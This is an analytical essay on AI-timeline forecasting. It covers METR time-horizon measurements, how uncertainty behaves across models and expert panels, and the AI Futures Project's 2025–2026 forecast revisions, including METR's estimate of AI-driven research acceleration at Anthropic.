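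If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would weaken AI-driven progress but not stop it. Suppose compute grows by 50% a year and AI adds enough labor to effectively triple the research workforce each year. The formula behind the table above then gives growth of 0.53 orders of magnitude, up from 0.23 without the added labor. That seems a better guide than either extreme, but the formula is based on human research teams, and nobody has tested it on a workforce made up mostly of AI.

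Forecasters still disagree widely about the feedback. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more capable than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

This disagreement greatly affects the worked example. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to the severe slowdown and to AI keeping growth at one order of magnitude a year after 2030. Before the evidence, the interval is still 2.6 years wide. One standard deviation of bad news now leaves it at 2.5 years instead of widening it to 5.0, and the average over all results is also about 2.5. So an even chance that AI makes up for the slowdown is enough to stop the interval from widening on average, although very bad news would still make it several times wider.

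### When the slowdown begins

The example also assumes a known starting date, which no forecaster has. OpenAI's 2025 projection has growth slowing from about 2028, the limit on lithography machines might start to matter in 2029, and research hiring may hold up into the early 2030s. Moving the severe slowdown by a single year changes the result completely:

| Start of the severe slowdown | 80% interval before the evidence | Average 80% interval afterwards |
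|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 11.4 years | 8.8 years |
| January 2030 | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| January 2031 | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Each of the three equally likely | 5.6 years | 5.1 years |

Learning about the requirement widens the interval on average only if the slowdown begins between about November 2029 and April 2030, or equivalently, if the forecaster gives a 6% to 12% chance to arrival after the slowdown has begun. If the slowdown begins earlier in 2029, the interval already reaches far into the slow years, so the same information narrows it on average. If it begins in 2031, few results are bad enough to push the late end that far.

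In the last row, the forecaster does not know when the slowdown starts and learns nothing about it from the evidence about the requirement. The interval is more than twice as wide as with a known start in 2030, because it must also cover an early slowdown. On average, the evidence narrows the interval, but about a third of the possible results widen it, and a result one standard deviation worse than expected widens it from 5.6 years to 8.9.

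News about when the slowdown will begin can have an even larger effect. If this forecaster learns that it will begin in 2029, the interval doubles to 11.4 years, even though their view of what the milestone requires has not changed. If they learn that it will begin in 2030 or 2031, the interval shrinks to 2.6 years. A report on orders for lithography machines could therefore change the width of an arrival forecast more than a year of benchmark results would.

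Most published forecasts lie outside the narrow band in which the interval widens on average. The 80,000 Hours article very roughly gives 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both forecasts give far more than 12% to arrival after a slowdown around 2030, so their 80% intervals should already include the slow years. The band matters more for people who are about 90% sure that AI will reach the milestone this decade, a group that has probably grown during 2026. If they get bad news about the requirement, their intervals could widen from a few years to a decade or more.

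## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do when models disagree

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as once calling METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who use these measurements still disagree about the shape of the curve, which point on it matters, and whether it describes real work. These disagreements can widen a forecast even as each model behind it becomes more precise.

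### From test results to a horizon

In early 2026 METR's test suite had about 230 tasks, which would take a skilled person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. An AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the system's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

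The human times are uncertain too. METR uses the geometric mean of the times hired professionals took in successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if nobody completed the task. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. A rough correction would lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

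Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fragile a single estimate can be. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to about seven hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowers the 12-hour estimate to nine, although that record would be strictly better than the real one. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

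METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of this. The suite was also running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate.

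### The pace is better known than the level

METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days (roughly six and a half months) since 2019. The recent pace is faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal's article gives 3.6 months for the latest data.

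Independent work mostly supports a recent doubling time of four to five months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results and gets 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of machine-learning problems and gets 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. But it puts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

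*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds the same contrast in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Errors in the level of the time horizon affect forecast dates less than their size suggests. If horizons double every four months, a threefold error shifts every forecast date by about six months, and even the huge interval for Opus 4.6 spans only about 15 months of progress. The same error shifts dates more when growth is slower. At seven months per doubling, the Opus 4.6 interval spans more than two years.

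The level may be wrong by far more than a factor of three for the work forecasters care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best systems on 1 September with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use in their own research. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of 133. If that ratio stayed constant, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark by about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would mean that the horizon on real work is also rising more slowly than the benchmark trend.

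The comparison is loose because Naam derives the 26.7 hours from a general capability index instead of measuring it, and has no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. METR's update still partly supports the general complaint. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who expects judgement to be the last obstacle to automated research has reason to give the software trend less weight.

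### Is growth exponential or faster?

If the length of tasks AI can do grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same time, while if it grows superexponentially, each doubling takes less time than the one before. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The faster doublings since March 2025 have strengthened the case for a superexponential trend.

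Some forecasters expect superexponential growth because they expect an AI that eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length. If people would succeed at more than half of the tasks of any given length, so would this AI. Its success rate would not fall to 50% at any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend is finite on every date, so anyone who expects such an AI by a particular year must expect growth to become faster than exponential before then.

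One objection to the argument that AI's time horizon will eventually become infinite is that people also fail at long tasks. METR's human times come from successful attempts, and for some tasks no hired professional succeeded. If skilled people completed only 30% of ten-year projects, an AI that completed 40% would be better than they are and would still have a finite 50% horizon. Even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, we can't tell from this argument when that will happen, and growth could stay exponential until long after AI has automated coding.

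Cotra gives another reason to expect shorter doubling times. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people routinely split a year of software work into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on software projects of any size by giving the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. That seems right, and it suggests that longer tasks are harder, but by less than their length implies.

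Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Systems that improved steadily would appear to speed up as they crossed the two-to-30-minute range. This can't explain the whole acceleration, since horizons have kept doubling quickly well beyond 30 minutes.

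Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, so none can be used to tell whether ability itself grows exponentially. Forecasters can partly avoid this objection, because predicting a date only requires the trend to continue in the chosen unit up to a threshold in that same unit. But nobody is sure what the threshold is.

Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is an 80% horizon of one working year, and Lifland's is 125 working years, which is seven doublings longer. The table starts from an 80% horizon of one eight-hour day and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. In the last row, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one, so n doublings take 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

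| How the horizon grows | Time to one working year | Time to 125 working years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every seven months | 4.6 years | 8.7 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubles every four months | 2.7 years | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 0.7 years |

In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even a very large disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only nine months. Evidence for superexponential growth would therefore narrow the forecast and move it earlier. The forecast would widen and move later if evidence pointed to a return to seven-month doublings.

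Forecasters can't expect that evidence soon. After one year, horizons would be eight times as long with steady four-month doublings and about ten times as long with shrinking ones, a difference smaller than METR's error bars. After two years, they would be 64 and about 415 times as long, which should be easy to tell apart, but with shrinking doublings they would already have passed one working year by then.

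A third possibility is that the recent speed-up is temporary. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* attributed it to rapid growth in reinforcement learning and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November data show no slowdown so far, but slower growth in computing power could still cause one.

### Variance within models and between them

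A forecaster who takes several models seriously can give each a weight and average their distributions. The law of total variance then applies with the choice of model in place of the unseen evidence:

overall variance = average variance within the models + variance of the models' means

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an early model, centred on 2028 with a standard deviation of one year, and a late model, centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of two years. New data then reduce the standard deviations to 0.7 and 1.5 years, but also move the late model's centre to 2034.

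| | Early model | Late model | Variance within | Variance between | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2028 ± 1 | 2032 ± 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 years |
| After | 2028 ± 0.7 | 2034 ± 1.5 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 3.2 years |

Each model's forecast is now narrower, but the mixture of the two is wider because their centres are six years apart instead of four. The mixture's 80% interval also widens, from about 6.6 years to 7.9. Its entropy, however, falls by roughly 0.15 bits, because narrowing the forecasts lowers entropy slightly more than reducing their overlap raises it. Once the forecasts no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not change the entropy.

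This forecaster's result is consistent with the rule that variance falls on average. Suppose the new data measure each model's inputs separately and do not favour either model. For the late model's standard deviation to fall from two years to 1.5, its centre must be expected to move about 1.3 years earlier or later. There was about a 7% chance that it would move at least two years later. Averaged over all possible results, the overall variance falls from 6.5 to 5.9, but there is a 36% chance that it rises, even though both models are certain to become narrower.

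To reduce the variance between models, a forecaster needs results that the models predict differently. More precise timing of METR's tasks would sharpen any extrapolation based on them, but it would do little to show whether doubling times are getting shorter or whether success on well-defined software tasks carries over to research. A team could spend a year improving the inputs to every model and still publish a wider forecast.

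### Three methods with similar answers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues said the original method had "huge weaknesses", partly because no one knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Their favourite alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

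The threshold is clearer than with time horizons, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In staff surveys at Anthropic, the figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though employees may well exaggerate. If today's uplift were 1.2, Kokotajlo's other estimates would give 33 months instead of 21.

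The other new method uses revenue. The forecasters fitted the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to a general index of AI capability and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed what the company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

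All three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. How much the agreement should have raised their confidence depends on how independent the methods' errors are. Suppose each method's error has a standard deviation of two years. If the errors are independent, the error of the three methods' average has a standard deviation of 1.2 years. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation is 1.9 years, hardly better than a single method's.

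The measurements themselves are fairly independent. Mistiming a METR task doesn't change a company's accounts, for example, and METR's tasks don't depend on how enthusiastic an employee is. But in the full model, each method only helps set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The same model then determines how quickly effective compute grows and how much automation speeds up that growth. The same few people also chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that they might still have favoured their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting its inputs.

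Highly correlated methods agree closely whether they are right or wrong, so agreement among these three methods is decent evidence against a mistake in any one data source but very weak evidence against a mistake in the model they share.

### Models that nobody listed

From METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues inferred in November that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of the distributions they had produced with the shared model in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They examined several possible explanations for the model's error, including wrong inputs and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 estimate is disputed, and events with a 4% probability do happen. Still, a forecaster who sees such an unlikely result should suspect that the list of models is incomplete.

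One remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, "something else", and give it a broad distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a detailed model with a standard deviation of two years and 10% to a catch-all with the same centre and a standard deviation of eight years. Then a result arrives that had a 4% chance under the detailed model and, at a guess, a 30% chance under the catch-all. The catch-all's share rises from 10% to 45%, and the overall standard deviation rises from 3.2 years to 5.6.

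The 30% is the weak point, since nobody can calculate how likely a result is under an unspecified model. The catch-all is still useful because it makes the forecaster respond to the surprise immediately. Without it, the standard deviation would stay at two years until somebody thought of a replacement model, and then might change abruptly in either direction. A new model that explains the surprise well and gives precise dates can leave the forecast narrower than before.

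Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a similar allowance by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and published 60% and 80% instead. Halstead worried that weaknesses in AI systems' judgement and alignment might slow the growth of coding uplift, and also wanted to allow for "unknown unknowns". A catch-all for these should also allow for unexpectedly fast progress, which the November estimate suggested.

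### Dilation: when every result widens the range

Some forecasters refuse to weight their models. They might report that the chance of a milestone by 2030 is between 10% and 60%, depending on which model is right. Such a forecast is a set of probability distributions, and new evidence can widen the range of probabilities whichever result it gives. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, a 1993 paper by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, works out when this happens.

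In the simplest example, someone tosses a fair coin and hides it, so the probability of heads is exactly 50%. A sealed envelope, prepared separately, contains either a red card or a black one, and we know only that the probability of red is between 10% and 90%. A friend looks at both and reports only whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

The chance of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. The chance of heads and red together is ½p, so after a report of a match, the probability of heads is ½p divided by ½, which is p. After a report of no match, it is 1 − p. Because p could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, either report widens the probability of heads from exactly 50% to that same range, and the observer knows this before asking.

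For any single value of p the ordinary rule holds, because p and 1 − p average to one half. The problem arises only when the observer keeps the whole set of values. Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed that dilation requires the set to include a distribution under which the evidence is irrelevant to the question, which here is the one with p at 50%. In practice, the observer does not know whether a match makes heads more or less likely.

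Many philosophers consider this a serious argument against using sets of probabilities. Suppose the observer judges every bet by its worst case and can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the coin shows heads. Before the report, the ticket is worth 50 cents, so the observer buys it. After either report, its worst-case value is 10 cents, so the observer refuses. The observer would therefore pay to avoid hearing the report, although it is free and can be ignored. In a 2010 paper, Roger White used a similar coin puzzle to argue that it is absurd to give up a known 50% chance because of a report whose relevance one can't assess.

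James Joyce replied the same year that the wider range correctly describes the new situation. The observer now has evidence connected to the coin in an unknown way, and a flat 50% would not reflect that. The betting problem is also less severe if the observer chooses a policy in advance, because buying the ticket whatever the friend reports has an expected profit of ten cents for every value of p. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern likewise argue that people who use sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information.

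A forecaster can avoid dilation by giving p a probability distribution, and for most forecasts a rough one is probably better than none. If the average value of p is 50%, the chance of heads stays at 50% after either report. If the average is 70%, the chance of heads becomes 70% after a match and 30% otherwise.

Something close to dilation could widen AI forecasts when people disagree about what a result means. A very high benchmark score suggests earlier arrival if it reflects general ability, but it could suggest later arrival if a company got it by diverting effort to narrow training on similar problems. A low score is ambiguous for the same reasons. If a forecaster won't say how likely each reading is, either score can widen the reported range. Forecasters could prevent much of this widening by agreeing on an interpretation before the results come in.

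### A panel can widen while its members narrow

A pooled forecast usually averages several people's distributions, so its variance has the same two parts. The spread between members can be much larger than a panel's headline figures suggest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

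The two medians are only three years apart, but the dates within each group could still vary widely. A group could have the same median whether its members all gave nearly the same date or half said 2035 and half said 2065. The condition also excludes every date after 2100, so a pool of these answers would be narrower than a pool of unconditional ones.

Suppose half of a panel's forecasts are centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of eight years, and the other half on 2055 with a standard deviation of 12. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 12.7 years. After a year of strong benchmark results, the first half of the panel considers them decisive and moves to 2034, with a standard deviation of five years. The second half thinks they show mainly that AI is good at checkable tasks, and moves to 2056, with a standard deviation of ten. Every member has become more certain, but the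 pooled forecast's standard deviation has risen to 13.5 years, and its mean has moved two and a half years earlier.

Part of this widening comes from the pooling method. The organisers gave both halves equal weight before and after the results, as if the results had no bearing on whose view was better. Suppose the first half had given those results a 45% chance and the second half only 15%. A single forecaster who had started with the pooled distribution would weight the halves three to one in favour of the first, and the standard deviation would fall to 11.6 years instead of rising.

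Panels can reweight their members this way only if they ask for short-term predictions, such as next year's time horizon, as well as distant dates. Even then, one year's predictions are a small sample. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March that looked much too low, and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, a working week, falls between the two forecasts, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Reweighting the panel in March would have penalised the January forecast more than the November figure justifies.

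## One team's forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model on 30 December 2025, then revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland took part in all four rounds, so the changes in their forecasts resemble a single forecaster learning from evidence much more than the changes in the IPCC's ranges do. One member of the team also predicted how different kinds of news would affect the forecast's width.

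### From simulation to forecast

AI Futures Project describes the model's three stages as automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion. The first stage ends when effective compute reaches the level required for an Automated Coder (AC). The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI already is at choosing experiments, and how fast that skill improves. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves, reaching TED-AI on the way to superintelligence.

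Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so each forecaster gives a probability distribution for each one. The program draws a value from every distribution, calculates the resulting dates, and repeats this many times. The collected dates are the model's output. Each forecaster then adjusts the output by hand for whatever the model leaves out, so the result is a personal judgement.

In this model, the dates of later milestones spread out more when coding takes longer to automate. With Lifland's December inputs, 17% of all runs produced a self-improvement loop at least as strong as the one behind *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of the runs where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. So when coding is automated early, the later milestones tend to follow soon after. Kokotajlo doubted this link, arguing that if coding takes a long time to automate, companies will by then have so much computing power that the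 remaining steps could go very quickly.

### A prediction about width

The reader asked whether the 2026 data would reduce the uncertainty about AC. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, a forecaster said the data should do so on average, "or else we're messing something up". The forecaster said the team would probably become at least slightly more confident if AC seemed closer or about as far away as before. But the team might become less confident if AC seemed further away, the forecaster said, because the distribution has a long right tail and because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years.

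This agrees with the rule that weak evidence of slower progress widens a right-skewed forecast. The forecaster gave no numbers and did not name a measure of width. The choice of measure matters because new evidence has to reduce the variance on average, but not the width of the 80% interval.

In December, Kokotajlo also listed what would change his forecast. He would move it earlier if benchmark progress stayed fast or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if revenue grew twofold or less. He thought the benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

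His other remark that he had private information pointing to earlier dates is harder to defend. He said he planned to revisit the forecast within three months and expected to move it earlier. A consistent forecaster who expects that should move the forecast at once. He may have wanted time to check the information, but readers who relied on the December forecast got later dates than he expected to give them soon afterward.

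### Dates for an Automated Coder

Three of the four rounds included forecasts for AC. The table keeps the model's output separate from the forecasters' judgements.

| Round and forecaster | Basis | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Lifland | Model | – | late 2030 | 2062 |
| December 2025, Lifland | Judgement | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Judgement | about January 2027 | late 2029 | before 2050 |
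| April 2026, Lifland | Judgement | – | mid-2030 | – |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Judgement | – | mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026, Lifland | Judgement | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Judgement | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| August 2026, Halstead | Model | – | – | about 2035 |
| August 2026, Halstead | Judgement | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

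The outer dates for Kokotajlo's December forecast are approximate. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Since AC should come before AGI, his 90% date for AC must fall before 2050.

Adjustments made by hand pushed the late ends of these intervals much later. Lifland moved the 90% date from 2062 to 2085, which accounts for 23 of the 57.5 years in the December interval. About 15 of the 23 years in Halstead's interval came from a similar adjustment. Lifland's main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. An earlier adjustment of this kind had worked well. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coding, but Lifland published 2030, which looked more accurate by December 2025.

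### What moved the dates in April and August

Most of the April change came from new data. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's enlarged task suite, added three recent AI models, and shortened its estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. The median estimate had been 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now used 4 and Lifland 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier, roughly a third of the total shift in his median. This is a parameter change, although a new AI model prompted it.

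Evidence from outside the model was consistent with its results. Within nine months of its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay that move.

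The August changes were mostly structural, and some pushed the dates later. Besides adding the two alternatives to the time horizon, Lifland and colleagues corrected the approximation that AI contributes nothing to current progress. That approximation had made the forecast dates too early. They also began to simulate the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect, which slowed the later stages.

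The main new data concerned research taste. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on checkable tasks. Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI research taste improves and how much it matters. Kokotajlo didn't change his because they were already about as high as Lifland's new ones.

### Did earlier dates bring narrower forecasts?

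Lifland's 80% interval shrank from 57.5 years to about 43 between December and August. With both forecasts counted from the end of December 2025, the ratio of the time until the late end to the time until the early end also fell, from 39 to 31. If each forecast is counted from its own publication date, the ratio rises from 39 to 53, but only because the early end was so close by August.

The right tail shortened less than the rest of the distribution. Counted from December, Lifland's median wait fell by 38%, but the wait until his 90% date fell by only 24%. This seems reasonable, because a year of good results from coding agents is weak evidence about whether AC will take until 2070.

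Kokotajlo's interval almost certainly narrowed by much more. In August it was just over three years wide. In December, his median was nearly three years later than his 10% date. For the December interval to have been as narrow as the August one, he would have had to put 40% of his probability into about six months around the start of 2030.

The 10% dates hardly moved, but Kokotajlo's chance of arrival per month more than doubled. In December, he gave about a 9% chance of arrival in the next 12 months. In August, he gave a 10% chance of arrival in the five months or less that remained until January 2027.

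The results fit the first half of the prediction, but this was a weak test. August's forecasts assumed for the first time that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which removes some late dates without any evidence. Kokotajlo's reason for greater confidence was that three extrapolation methods agreed, which would presumably have made him somewhat more confident even if they had agreed on a later date.

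All three revisions in 2026 moved the forecasts earlier, so they cannot be used to test what happens when dates move later. Three moves in the same direction do not by themselves indicate bias, because if each revision was equally likely to go either way, there was a one in eight chance that all three would be earlier.

The forecasters did not converge, either. Lifland's August interval was about 13 times as wide as Kokotajlo's, though they used the same equations and saw nearly the same evidence. The gap between their medians shrank from about two and a half years in December to just over two in August, but Lifland's median wait, counted from December, rose from 1.7 times Kokotajlo's to 2.2 times.

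A reader pointed out a similar trend in the forecasters' dates for TED-AI. One of the forecasters replied that neither the ratio nor the difference between their medians shows how much the disagreement matters, because medians of one day and ten days away would call for much the same action. The forecaster still found the lack of convergence "somewhat concerning".

### The lengthening of 2025

The team's forecasts had moved later during 2025, which allows a partial test of whether later dates come with a longer right tail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, while his most likely year stayed at 2027. In the later forecast that Toby Ord describes, his most likely year was 2028 and his median 2030. The gap between the two had doubled from one year to two, which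 is consistent with a longer right tail.

The models changed in the same direction. With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for superhuman coding was five years later than the old model's, and the new model gave only a 9% chance to dates before the old median. That left about 41% of the new forecast in the five years between the two medians. The old median was no later than 2028, less than four years after the old model was published, so the same share of the old forecast must have fallen within less than four years, which means that at least the early half of the forecast had widened.

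However, new data had little to do with it. AI Futures Project gives approximate causes for the five-year delay:

- About two years came from a weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and it had a bug in the way it filled in the intermediate stages.
- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
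- About one year came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from new parameter estimates. Slower than expected growth in METR's 80% time horizon accounts for 0.6 years of this.

Direct evidence about AI progress therefore caused only about an eighth of the delay, and corrections to the model's structure caused more than half. The law of total variance doesn't cover a forecaster who finds a mistake in the model. The reply about uncertainty also came after the new model, so its author may well have had this delay in mind. The episode makes the prediction more plausible but doesn't test it independently.

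### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The November revision is based mainly on METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

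METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

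METR offered two explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace. METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this attribution. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers. METR added that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence.

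The estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule this out, but *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. On that reading, Anthropic is still accelerating, but by less than METR's headline figure.

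Outsiders differed on how surprising the result was. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI's effect on AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 times in September. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

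### From a speed-up to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up research by a factor of 1.7, which roughly matches crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. In August, the team had estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace of *AI 2027*. Their new estimate put AI's effect on research speed at the level the scenario had projected for five months later.

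The November forecasts concern SAR instead of AC, so they can't extend the table above. Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Forecast date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the growing speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
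| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They themselves thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The methods mostly agree to within a year, but much of their data comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its capability scores exaggerate the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

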